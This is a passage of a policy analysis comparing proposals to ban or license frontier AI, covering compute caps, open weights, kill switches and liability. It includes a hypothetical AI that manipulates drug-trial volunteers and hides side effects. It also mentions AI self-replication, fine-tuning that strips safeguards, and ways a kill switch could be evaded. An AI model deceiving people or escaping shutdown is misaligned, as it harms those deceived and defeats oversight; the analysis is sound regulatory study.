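He says that oversight could be limited to usage figures, with no access to data or models. He concedes that the result would look "a lot like a nationalization of computation" within each country, though he prefers that to governments taking over the AI itself. The system would get harder to run as chips improve. He cites a study that found the price of a given performance fell about 30 per cent a year, and warns that the hardware for powerful AI might become uncomfortably small. Reaching his limit on running speed takes 100,000 H100 chips, which cost about $3 billion in 2025. If prices kept falling at that rate, equivalent chips would cost about $90 million ten years later.

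The MIRI draft agreement avoids having to judge whether a model is superintelligent by prohibiting new training above a fixed amount of compute. Its drafters expect this limit to be low enough that nobody could reach superintelligence under it. To verify compliance, member countries would locate existing AI chips, monitor how people use them, and allow only very small clusters outside the monitored sites. The paper sets out the agreement in stages so that governments can start from today's situation, and an appendix covers ways to find chips that companies have already bought.

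A low cap is much harder to verify than a high one. An H100 at full speed performs about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a year. Breaking Aguirre's training cap within a year would therefore take about 32,000 chips and roughly 40 megawatts of power, which a country would struggle to hide. Breaking MIRI's cap would take 32 chips, which fit in four servers and draw about 40 kilowatts. At half speed, it would take eight servers. Satellite images and power bills would not reveal a site that small, so MIRI's proposal has to rely on tracking individual chips from the factory onwards. Some chips sold before the agreement would surely stay hidden.

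MIRI's researchers can reply that one hidden run at their limit wouldn't produce superintelligence, since companies have already trained far larger models. Someone cheating would need many such runs or a much larger one, and each would increase the chance that an inspector or an employee noticed. This argument holds only while dangerous AI takes much more compute than the limit allows, so the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. That restriction would be the hardest to verify, because a researcher can work on an algorithm with a notebook.

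Past bans give mixed evidence on whether prohibition works. The Future of Life Institute cites the bans on human cloning and biological weapons as successes. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. This supports MIRI's emphasis on verification more than it supports the institute's optimism.

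### China and the order of steps

A Narrow Path proposes that countries adopt national prohibitions immediately and build the international institutions afterwards. This order is practical because a single parliament can act sooner than a treaty conference. It also assumes that early adopters won't lose so much in the meantime that they abandon their prohibitions, and that rivals will join them later.

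LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* sets out the usual objection. Chinese companies already produce models near the frontier. If American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, the risk of a rogue AI might be no lower, because it would come from a Chinese model instead. Chinese models would also catch up with American ones and eventually pass them. A rival that was nine months behind and kept its pace would catch up nine months into a twenty-year ban.

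Supporters of a ban often answer that an uncontrollable AI threatens the country that builds it, so China has its own reasons not to build one. The Future of Life Institute makes this argument and expects countries to restrain themselves once they recognise the danger. This is plausible for a system that everyone agrees is uncontrollable, but much less plausible before that, when each government has advisers who say that the next model will be manageable and very useful to the army. The objection to A Narrow Path is strongest at this earlier stage.

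Aguirre is more cautious. He says that China and the United States must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and that an agreement with strong verification should then assure each side that the other isn't cheating. His example plan begins with an American pause, but the United States would tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to take similar steps. That condition makes the first move less risky for the United States, but it also gives a suspicious rival reason to doubt that the pause will last.

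He would also endorse A Narrow Path, which he describes as a more centralised plan that sends all frontier development through one international body. He expects it to need even more political will than his own plan. Such a body would end the race between countries by giving them a shared project, but China and the United States would first have to agree on who runs it, where the computers are and who gets to use the results.

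MIRI proposes making the United States and China joint leaders of the coalition from the start. If both accept monitoring at the same time, neither has to trust the other for long. This removes the weakness in A Narrow Path's order of steps, but little can happen until the two governments agree. LawAI's article proposes "trade throttling" to get a deal, which is at least an attempt to explain why Beijing would sign.

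### Calls for a ban since 2025

The October 2025 statement gave the idea its largest public audience. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement specified no compute figure, agency or penalty. None of the drafts include its condition about public support, and they let officials or governments decide when a ban ends.

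Some advocates have since asked for less. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind a widely read 2025 forecast of disaster, published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers said that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The delay would last about 14 years, compared with 20 in *A Narrow Path*. A delay with a fixed end date is easier to defend to someone who wants the technology eventually, but it can expire before anyone has solved the control problem. The October statement's conditions were meant to prevent that.

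Lawmakers have mostly chosen lighter rules. The EU's AI Act prohibits some AI practices, but Aguirre objects that it doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it could at most keep such systems off the European market without stopping anyone from developing them. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) counted three American states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. These laws regulate how developers manage risk and do not forbid superintelligence. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a federal draft that would set up independent verification but would not require government approval before a company deploys a model.

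In practice, the closest thing to a prohibition has come from the executive branch. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Such a block can stop a particular product, at least for a while, but the company can still train the next one.

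## Publishing model weights in the high tiers

A company cannot take back a model's weights once it publishes them, whereas a government that blocks a release can allow it later. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an office with a fast internet connection could download in a little over two hours. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to run it. Once a few thousand people have copies, the developer cannot find all the copies to delete them.

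Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, connect it to other software or fine-tune it, which can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Aguirre thinks it virtually certain that for every model with safeguards there will be a widely available one without them. He points out that Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model with safeguards, but a version without them had already leaked.

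Suppose a company discovers, three months after releasing a chatbot, that it is good at breaking into hospital computer systems. If the company runs the model only on its own computers, it can block requests for help with these attacks the same day. If it has published the weights, attackers keep their copies, and hospitals have to repair their software while the attacks continue.

Ball's own draft statute defines an open-weights release as one that makes the weights available for download, and an open-source release as one that also provides the code and training data under a recognised licence. The 2024 CAIP bill refers to "open source", but the dispute over it is about the weights.

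### The weights permit and section 8(k)

Suppose Marram, the imaginary company that applied for the four permits, wanted to publish its finished model. Its weights permit would be the first obstacle, because the agency scores applicants on how well they prevent theft, identify their customers and give access only to permit holders, and a company that lets anyone download the weights does none of these things.

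Everyone who downloaded the model would apparently need a permit too, since each permit covers the right to hold a particular set of weights. If 10,000 people applied in one year, each application needed three judges, and each judge could handle six cases a year, the agency would need 5,000 judges. A fine-tuned copy is a different set of weights and would need another permit. Mowshowitz reads the bill as making it a misdemeanour to use a frontier model without a permit, which would mean that most hobbyists who tried Marram's model were breaking the law.

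The drafters still seem to have wanted open-source developers to be able to win approval. They exempted these developers from application fees, and in section 8(k) they told the agency to consider the benefits of open development fairly alongside its risks, including the risk that a model found to be dangerous might be impossible to remove from the market. The section also bars automatic decisions, so officials would have to score every application against all the criteria.

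The Center for AI Policy gave the government stricter advice at about the same time. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

### The deployment criteria applied to open weights

Marram would also need a deployment permit. The table compares what it could offer on each criterion if it ran the model itself and if it published the weights.

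| Criterion | If Marram runs the model | If Marram publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | Correct bad behaviour as it appears | Users can fine-tune the alignment away |
| Traceability | Keep records of accounts and requests | Put a hidden mark in the outputs, which users may remove |
| No use where AI safety laws are inadequate | Refuse customers there | Nothing |
| No later changes that raise the risk | Approve or refuse each change | Remove dangerous knowledge before release |
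| Monitoring and shutdown | Watch use and switch the model off | Ask hosting companies to stop; private copies keep running |
| Low danger of speeding up AI research, or of surviving and spreading by itself | Test before and after release | Test before release |
| Low danger of direct catastrophe | Test before and after release | Test before release |

Mowshowitz gives open weights zero on each of the first five rows, so an open model would fail five of his eight criteria (the sixth row combines two). Each criterion is worth ten points and the pass mark is 60, so Marram would score 30 with perfect scores on the other three.

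A score of zero is probably too harsh for traceability and later changes. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes tamper-resistant designs as promising, along with "machine unlearning", which means training a model to lose selected knowledge while keeping the rest. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology would be safer to publish. Users could try to retrain it in virology, so the agency would want to know how hard that was. It could give a team of testers 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for sixteen H100s, to try to recover the missing ability. Even with half marks on both criteria, Marram would have only 40 points.

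Mowshowitz concluded that publishing the weights of a high-concern model must be illegal if the government takes its own criteria seriously. He read section 8(k) as mostly a test of whether a supposedly open model might not really be open. He would consider letting developers share source code or training data, but not weights. He considered the criteria reasonable and thought anyone who accepts that high-concern models are dangerous should expect publishing their weights to be illegal. He asked defenders of open weights for a plan that would meet the bill's aims without such restrictions, and said none had offered one.

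His argument works well for a model with a known dangerous ability. But a model can also be high-concern only because it is near the frontier, and that status is temporary. If Marram's model had no dangerous abilities, the company could presumably publish it without a permit once others had moved ahead, perhaps a year late. The bill would therefore delay many open releases and permanently block those of models with dangerous abilities.

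That still burdens open developers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding them back in this way. It concedes that the risks are better understood behind the frontier than at it, and that users can sometimes remove a model's refusals very easily.

Section 8(k) doesn't solve the scoring problem, because the scored criteria don't include the benefits of openness. An agency could approve Marram's application if it gave those benefits 30 points, but not if it gave them five. The drafters left that choice to whoever writes the rubric, though they could have settled it in the bill.

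### The case for open release

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that open release gives people free access to expensive technology, and so promotes competition and innovation. Aguirre doubts that open release does much to counter concentrated power. He compares AI with operating systems, where Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate despite open alternatives. He prefers public or non-profit AI development under strong safety rules. Meta's argument seems stronger for small companies that build products on a model than for anyone hoping to replace the largest developers.

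One argument for publishing weights is that it helps research. A scientist can examine a published model's weights, change them to see what happens, and repeat the experiment years later. A company that sells access to a closed model may allow none of this and can retire the model whenever it likes.

The security argument is partly about dependence. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June 2026 because of export controls, its customers lost a tool they had paid for. No government could have taken a published model from them so easily. Publication can't be undone, which worries the safety groups but benefits these users. New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) adds public safety and American geopolitical interests to the list of benefits.

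Stanford HAI (2024) asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or search engines. If a novice who tries to make a pathogen has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with existing tools and a 3 in 10,000 chance with a new open model, the marginal risk is 2 in 10,000. The comparison is fair, since banning a model that adds no risk would make nobody safer. But nobody can measure such small chances well, and ten successive models could each add too little risk to matter and still add a lot together.

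The Commerce Department heard these arguments in 2024, when Biden's executive order had it consult the public about open weights. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that July. According to the Benton Institute's summary, the NTIA advised the government to build up its ability to monitor the risks but not to restrict open weights immediately, and was willing to consider compulsory audits and disclosures. The CAIP bill would make a developer persuade regulators before publishing, whereas the NTIA's approach lets the developer publish unless the government finds a reason to step in, which might happen too late to recall the copies.

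### RT-3's kill switch

Aguirre's tier table has no rule on open weights, but its RT-3 requirements would rule out publishing them in nearly all cases. One requirement is a kill switch that nobody can remove. If a developer put the switch in the program that runs the model, users could run the model with a different program. If the developer trained the model to stop on receiving a secret code, users could train that behavior away or keep the code from reaching the model.

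A switch in the chips would be harder to remove. Aguirre's chips would need permission to run, and an authority could turn a model off by refusing to renew that permission. But his stricter hardware checks start at clusters of about 1,000 H100s, so a copy running on sixteen chips would escape them. The authority would also have to know which model a chip was running, or it might shut down a data centre's unrelated work.

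Publication can also put a model in a higher tier. Aguirre counts a system as strong in autonomy if people can easily make it act by itself, and users can modify a published model in any way they can think of. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, is general and arguably expert at many tasks. An assessor who thought it easy to turn into an agent would put it in RT-3, and its developer could not lawfully have published it. The Future of Life Institute put GPT-3 in its Tier 1 for being general but inaccurate, so a model of that quality would be much easier to publish.

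RT-2 requires national authorities to approve the safety case in every country where people can use the model. A company that sells access can start in a few countries and add others later, but a published model is available everywhere at once, so a single country's refusal would put the developer in breach.

### Gladstone and ControlAI

Gladstone's plan is the most direct. TIME reported that it urged authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with possible prison sentences. In Section 8(k), the Center for AI Policy therefore clearly declined to follow a plan it broadly praised.

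ControlAI proposes no separate licence for holding or publishing weights, but its general rules would affect both. Its British brief would forbid deploying a system without a robust safety case, even below the compute thresholds. In the version for other countries, ControlAI calls for licensing that keeps models safe before, during and after development. A developer cannot promise that copies outside its control will stay safe. The regulator could order a published model shut down, but only the developer and the hosting companies would be able to comply.

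That version also prohibits unauthorised replication, which in context means an AI copying itself. An agent built on closed weights would have to steal them before it could copy itself, while one built on published weights could download them from a public website.

California's vetoed S.B. 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model under their control. Developers could comply with that rule, but publishing the weights ended most of the duty. A legislator who wants to allow open release has to accept that gap or require stronger evidence of safety before publication.

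### The gap between open and closed models

Before DeepSeek's success, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind closed ones (*Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, 2024). OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its rival four months later, as Adler notes in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025). The lead then widened again, as OpenAI and Anthropic released much better closed models within months (Centre for Future Generations, *Beyond the binary*). Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the usual lag at 6 to 12 months.

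DeepSeek is Chinese, and LawAI notes that Chinese companies already produce models near the frontier. If only the United States adopted the CAIP bill, these companies could keep publishing their models, and Americans could download them in an afternoon. Law-abiding companies would stop using the models, but the lack of a permit would be unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack. This supports the Center for Data Innovation (2024), which compared restrictions on open models to past attempts to restrict encryption and predicted that they would be ineffective and slow American innovation.

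A national restriction could still give defenders time to prepare. If an American company would otherwise have published a frontier model immediately, and the nearest Chinese open model was nine months behind, the restriction would delay the open release of that level of ability by nine months. Software companies could use the time to fix the flaws the model was good at finding. Biological defences take longer, but the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked Congress to fund protective equipment, new medical countermeasures and ultraviolet disinfection, and a delay is more useful if a government uses it to develop these. The benefit is small if American companies keep their best models closed anyway.

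The institute also wanted Congress to close a loophole in a proposed export-control law, the ENFORCE Act. If the law barred a company from sending weights to a restricted country, the company could publish them instead, and anyone there could download them. In this case the restriction would work without Chinese cooperation, because its purpose is to keep American weights from a rival.

Restrictions might also push foreign customers towards Chinese models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act a day after the Secretary of State had reportedly told diplomats to play down talk of an American "kill switch". A foreign ministry might well prefer an open Chinese model that nobody can turn off to a closed American one under Washington's control, even if the Chinese model is a year behind. Aguirre's international agreement would remove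 that choice if China joined, since both countries' RT-3 systems would need a kill switch.

Without such an agreement, countries could at least adopt the same tests for publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the full version of the Centre for Future Generations' report, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish advanced models. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A Chinese regulator might accept such a test more readily than an American ban, because China also has reason to fear a published model that helps people make weapons.

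## Liability and penalties by tier

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control how people use them, but a court could still hold it liable for the resulting harm. Several of the drafts use this liability, along with prison sentences, to enforce their permits and tiers.

In a hypothetical example from the magazine Noema, a drug company uses an AI system to run a trial of a drug with a significant risk of extreme side effects. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue.

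Under fault-based liability, or negligence, an injured volunteer must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care, for example that the model's developer skipped a deception test that careful developers run. If the developer ran every customary test and the model still deceived people, she would probably lose her case against the developer. Under strict liability, she would only have to prove that the system caused her injury.

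Joint and several liability matters when more than one party is responsible. Suppose a court awards the volunteer $2 million and assigns 70 per cent of the blame to the drug company and 30 per cent to the developer. If each owes only its own share and the drug company is bankrupt, she can collect only $600,000, from the developer. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $2 million from the developer, which then has to try to recover the other $1.4 million from the drug company.

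### Section 14 of the 2024 CAIP bill

According to Mowshowitz, section 14 gives AI developers a duty of care and also makes them strictly, jointly and severally liable. Private citizens and public authorities can sue, and courts can award punitive damages. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment.

The bill makes an exception for "bona fide error", meaning an honest mistake. The exception must be fairly narrow, because failing to foresee misalignment may also be an honest mistake, and the bill doesn't accept that as a defence. American debt-collection law has an exception with the same name for unintentional errors by collectors who maintain reasonable procedures to prevent them. On that model, the CAIP exception might protect a company whose employee typed the wrong limit into a monitoring system, but not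 one whose model turned out to be deceptive.

Mowshowitz supports strict liability for AI in principle, but he thought this version set the price "maximally high, at least within the range of sanity". He guessed that it went too far, though he noted that he is not a legal expert.

In his summary, the duty applies to "AI developers" without specifying a tier. Taken literally, that would make the developer of a low-concern spam filter strictly liable if the filter deleted someone's job offer, even though the developer has no other duties under the bill. A court might read the section more narrowly, because the bill's stated purpose is to reduce major security risks from frontier systems. The drafters could settle this by naming the tiers the duty covers. The other rules are easier to assign to tiers because they depend on the permits and the monthly tests.

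| Rule in the 2024 CAIP bill | Models it covers |
|---|---|
| Duty of care and strict liability | No tier named |
| Compulsory insurance | High-concern, if the agency makes it a permit condition |
| Felonies involving permits and applications | High-concern |
| Felony of defying an emergency order | Any model the order covers |
| Misdemeanour of using or improving a frontier model without a permit | High-concern |
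| Misdemeanour of sabotaging a benchmark score | Mostly medium-concern, where monthly testing applies |

Mowshowitz's only comment on compulsory insurance was "Yes, please." The insurance requirement is tied to permits, so a medium-concern developer could face strict liability without having to insure against it. A start-up with $5 million in the bank could not pay a $50 million judgment, so this gap would mainly hurt its victims. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) explains that the group kept liability reform in its 2025 bill and based permits on independent private audits. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could presumably help an insurer set premiums.

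### Prison sentences and the reason not to apply

The bill's sentences of ten to twenty-five years are for people who:

- ignore an emergency order they could have obeyed;
- train a model after the agency refuses a permit;
- knowingly break the conditions of a permit;
- knowingly make false statements in an application;
- fraudulently claim that they intend to take safety precautions.

Misdemeanours carry six months to a year of imprisonment, plus fines. They include using or improving a frontier model without a permit and recklessly failing to meet the bill's requirements.

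Mowshowitz noticed that this punishes people less for never applying than for going ahead after a refusal. Managers of a company that intends to train its model whatever the agency decides risk at most a year in jail if the company never applies, but at least ten years if it applies and is refused. The companies with the most alarming plans therefore have the strongest reason not to apply. The drafters could fix this by making it a felony to knowingly train a high-concern model without a permit. They could keep the misdemeanour for people who only use such a model, which Mowshowitz agreed was a different matter.

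Applications have a similar problem. Suppose Marram finds in testing that its model can discover new software vulnerabilities. If Marram tells the agency that the model can't, it commits a felony. If it leaves the test out, it has probably knowingly submitted an incomplete application, which is a misdemeanour, but in both cases the agency doesn't learn what the model can do. Mowshowitz was unsure where the line between the two offences was or should be.

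The length of the prison sentences troubled him less, because prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant knowingly broke the rules. He accepted that an engineer who ignored a permit's conditions might not deserve a decade in prison, and hoped prosecutors would pursue more senior people.

Congress's FRONTIER Act relies more on fines. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting rules. Publishing a report 30 days late could therefore cost a developer up to $30 million. A company spending hundreds of millions on a training run might treat that as a business expense, which its directors could not do with a prison sentence.

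### Aguirre's strict liability and its safe harbours

In Appendix C of his essay, Aguirre proposes classifying the creation and operation of AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. American courts already apply strict liability to activities in that category, such as blasting with explosives. Developers would be jointly and severally liable for any harm the system caused. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

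He then lists safe harbours, conditions under which a developer returns to ordinary fault-based liability. Any one of them appears to be enough:

- **Low compute:** the model is below a threshold at least ten times lower than his caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP in training and 10^19 FLOP/s in use.
- **Weak:** it performs below expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
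- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human control, even after modest modification.
- **Provably safe:** its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis finds negligible expected harm.

To claim most of these safe harbours, a developer would have to write a safety case and get an agency or an accredited auditor to approve it. For the compute harbour, it would only have to supply credible estimates of the model's training compute and maximum running speed.

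With this shortcut, liability would rise with the tier only for models that also took a lot of compute to train, so developers could avoid stricter liability by training efficiently. An agent that was strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence but took only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train would be in RT-3, and its developer would need a government's approval before training. Yet someone the agent injured would have to prove fault, because the model used little enough compute to qualify for the shortcut. Aguirre could close this gap by denying the compute harbour to RT-3 systems.

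The running-speed condition could have the opposite effect. If officials measured the speed of the whole cluster, a modest chatbot could lose its safe harbour by becoming popular enough to need about 10,000 H100 chips, which together reach 10^19 FLOP/s.

### The drug trial under both sets of rules

Suppose either of two systems could have recruited the injured volunteer. One is a small assistant, trained with 10^23 FLOP, that only sends messages and books appointments. The other is Marram's general agent, trained with 10^26 FLOP, which runs the whole trial by itself. In either case, the system hides the side effects from her and she suffers the same $2 million injury.

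Under section 14, as Mowshowitz summarises it, she has the same case against either developer. She has to show that the deception caused her injury, and the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the deception was unforeseeable. She may be more likely to collect damages from Marram, because the agency could have required it to buy insurance. The small developer might go bankrupt and leave her with whatever she could recover from the drug company.

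Under Aguirre's rules, the assistant qualifies for at least the low-compute and narrow safe harbours, so she must prove carelessness, perhaps by showing that the developer rewarded the system for sign-ups and never checked whether its messages were true. Marram's agent qualifies for no safe harbour, because its compute of 10^26 is not below even the highest threshold Aguirre would allow, and it is general, expert and active. Marram would owe her the full $2 million, even if the drug company had set up the agent badly.

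Aguirre's result seems better for the small developer, but it is hard on the volunteer. Her injury is the same in both cases, and the small model's records are no easier for her to get. A rule that made developers disclose their test results in court would help her without making every small developer strictly liable.

### Liability by size of harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, makes strict liability depend on the amount of damage as well as the model. It applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Harm to people and property can be added up over twelve months. The developer must have carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, a figure the bill leaves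 in brackets so that each state can choose its own. Strict liability would not apply to Marram, at exactly 10^26, or to a model built for a single task.

The injured volunteer could not use this act, since one injury falls far below its threshold. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. She would have a claim under that bill if the model was defective, and courts would consider its human control mechanisms, security and testing before release. Together, the bills apply a stricter rule to catastrophes than to ordinary accidents, with the odd result that a victim's family must prove a defect if 99 people die but not if 100 do.

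Developers often use contract clauses to pass liability to the businesses that use their models. The catastrophe act would void these clauses and rule out the defence that a model acted by itself. If a company fine-tuned another developer's model or distilled a new model from it, both could be liable, provided both met the act's definition of a frontier developer.

The act is arguably more lenient on open weights than the CAIP bill is. A developer that publishes weights is liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. The act's general rule for frontier models has no foreseeability requirement or time limit. A court would have to decide whether the specific rule replaces the general one. If it does, publishing a model's weights would reduce its developer's liability. The open-weights clause also uses the undefined term "high-capability AI model", evidently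 meaning a frontier model.

Legislators have proposed other ways to assign liability. New York's A08833, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), would impose strict liability on developers of models above a computing threshold, but only for injuries to people who were not using the model. The distinction has some logic, since bystanders, unlike users, can't refuse the terms of service. The federal AI LEAD Act departs furthest from tiers. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that it covers software that uses algorithms to help make decisions, so it would apply to a loan calculator as well as a frontier model. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical of such efforts and notes that trial lawyers, like other businesspeople, want to expand their market.

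### Whether liability should rise with the tier

The best argument for tying strict liability to the upper tiers is that reasonable care may not make those systems safe. Careful development removes most of the danger from a spam filter, but nobody yet knows which precautions would make a general agent safe. A careful developer could therefore still cause a disaster and owe nothing under negligence law. Mackenzie Arnold warned in a statement to the US Senate that courts may treat harm from unexpected capabilities as unforeseeable and decline to impose liability. If they do, developers of the least understood models would avoid liability most easily.

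On the other side, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence liability for companies that develop the large models behind many AI products. He calls negligence the common law's most general and flexible cause of action. This flexibility weakens the case for tiers, because courts already expect more care from people who do more dangerous things. A judge could demand much more care from Marram than from the spam filter's maker without a statutory threshold. But judges and juries would need to know what a careful AI laboratory does, and they might end up accepting whatever the industry usually does.

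Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It saves $100 million on average, so a strictly liable developer should pay for it. Under a negligence standard, the developer might skip it if no competitor used it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and that frontier systems worth more to society than they cost should still be profitable.

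That conclusion does not always hold, because developers keep only part of the value they create. Suppose a model gives society $10 billion of benefits, of which Marram keeps $1 billion, and causes $2 billion of harm on average. Releasing it would leave society $8 billion better off, but under strict liability Marram would lose $1 billion, so it would cancel the release. Under a negligence rule, a careful company may release a model that does more harm than good. When the possible harm is very large, releasing a harmful model is a worse mistake than cancelling a beneficial one, which supports strict liability for dangerous models but not for ordinary ones.

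Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims still have to prove what caused the harm. Suppose an attacker used three developers' chatbots before releasing a virus, and only one gave the crucial advice. If each chatbot is equally likely to have given it, the probability for each is one third, and civil courts normally require more than one half. The victims would lose against all three developers. Joint and several liability would not help, because it applies only to defendants already found liable.

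California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women injured by a drug their mothers had taken could not identify which company made it. The court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Market share is a poor guide to which chatbot an attacker used, but the usage records that the CAIP bill's deployment permit would require could identify the chatbot directly. Nobody would have such records for a published model running on private computers.

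**Insurance.** An insurer that covers harm from AI has an incentive to inspect its customers, and might charge less to those with better security. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. The American nuclear industry, which faces a similar problem, combines private insurance for each site with a pool to which all reactor owners contribute after a large accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability beyond that. Nearly a hundred reactors share the cost, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier AI laboratories at roughly five. If each contributed $2 billion, they would raise only $10 billion. That would cover the smaller catastrophes in the Future of Life Institute's act, but not a pandemic.

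**Harms too large for any firm to pay.** Suppose Marram is worth $50 billion and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but Marram can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million. Strict liability would therefore give it reason to consider only half a per cent of the expected harm when deciding how much to spend on safety. This shortfall is largest for the most dangerous models, which the tiers exist to control. Personal liability for executives helps a little, although an executive's fortune is also tiny next to $10 trillion.

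Noema's drug trial suggests a partial answer, which is to treat the case as a "near miss" for a much larger catastrophe, because a system that deceives patients might deceive its operators about something worse. A court could use punitive damages to charge the company for that larger risk while it can still pay. If each such case came with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $10 trillion disaster, the right charge would be $1 billion. However, the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. For a $2 million injury, that would usually limit punitive damages to about $18 million.

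These limits are a reason to combine liability with rules that apply earlier. Arnold recommends creating obligations earlier in a product's development for harms that are hard to control or remedy afterwards. Aguirre's appendix similarly asks legislators to set out when a court could order a company to stop developing a system with a high risk of public harm. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, and says administrative regulation would probably be preferable if only one could be chosen. It suggests that tort law could help fill the gap until strong regulation exists.

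The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about federal proposals, thinks liability for severe harms would give the other obligations force, as long as companies get no blanket safe harbour. Some proposals would instead reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability (U.S. Senate, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025, title clause).

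Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more limited exchange, in which government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteer. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used Marram's agent to attack a hospital, a certified Marram would be protected, whereas Aguirre would make it pay.

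Both schemes would rely on outside assessors, who might become lenient to win business. An assessor's mistake would do more harm under Ball's plan, because protection would extend to the most capable models. Aguirre would cover those models only if they were provably safe or their expected harm was negligible. But Ball's protection is for misuse by customers. In the drug trial, the company wanted an honest recruiter and the agent lied without being told to, so certification would probably not stop the volunteer from suing Marram.

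## Exemptions for low-concern models, academics and small developers

A liability safe harbour helps a developer only after somebody sues. The drafts are also meant to keep harmless work out of the system from the start, mainly by placing no duties on the lowest tier. Some add relief for developers in higher tiers who have little money or a clearly harmless product.

### What the drafts offer

The 2024 CAIP bill has four other kinds of relief, all in section 8, which covers permits:

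- a fast-track application form of less than two pages for specialised systems;
- free applications for research, fast-track and open-source projects;
- "support for small business";
- a grandfather clause for existing systems.

In Mowshowitz's summary, the short form covers self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, locating mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. He liked the start of the list better than the end. The bill apparently accepts image generators that work with "typically no more than thirty words of text", which is enough to request a fake photograph of a bombing.

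The form replaces a permit application, so it mainly helps developers of high-concern systems. A bank that trains its own fraud detector with 10^20 FLOP is in the lowest tier and has nothing to file. Mowshowitz guessed that the form was mostly meant for small fine-tuning jobs, where a company adapts a powerful general model to one of the listed uses.

ControlAI's brief has one comparable provision, which would automatically approve applications that do not significantly raise a licensed model's capabilities. It has no special terms for universities or small firms, and no grandfather clause for existing models. The training licence would not cover those models anyway, because it concerns future runs. But the prohibitions would apply to them from the first day, and every chatbot on sale would need a safety case.

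Aguirre uses the tiers themselves to spare harmless systems. His RT-1 is more permissive than the CAIP bill's lowest tier, because a narrow program like AlphaFold would stay in RT-1 even if its training took more than 10^24 FLOP. But authorities can decide whether to require a safety case in RT-1, so the maker of an excellent chess program would depend on an official's judgment. The tiers also make no allowance for a developer's size, so a professor and Google would have the same duties for the same system.

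### What a run costs at each threshold

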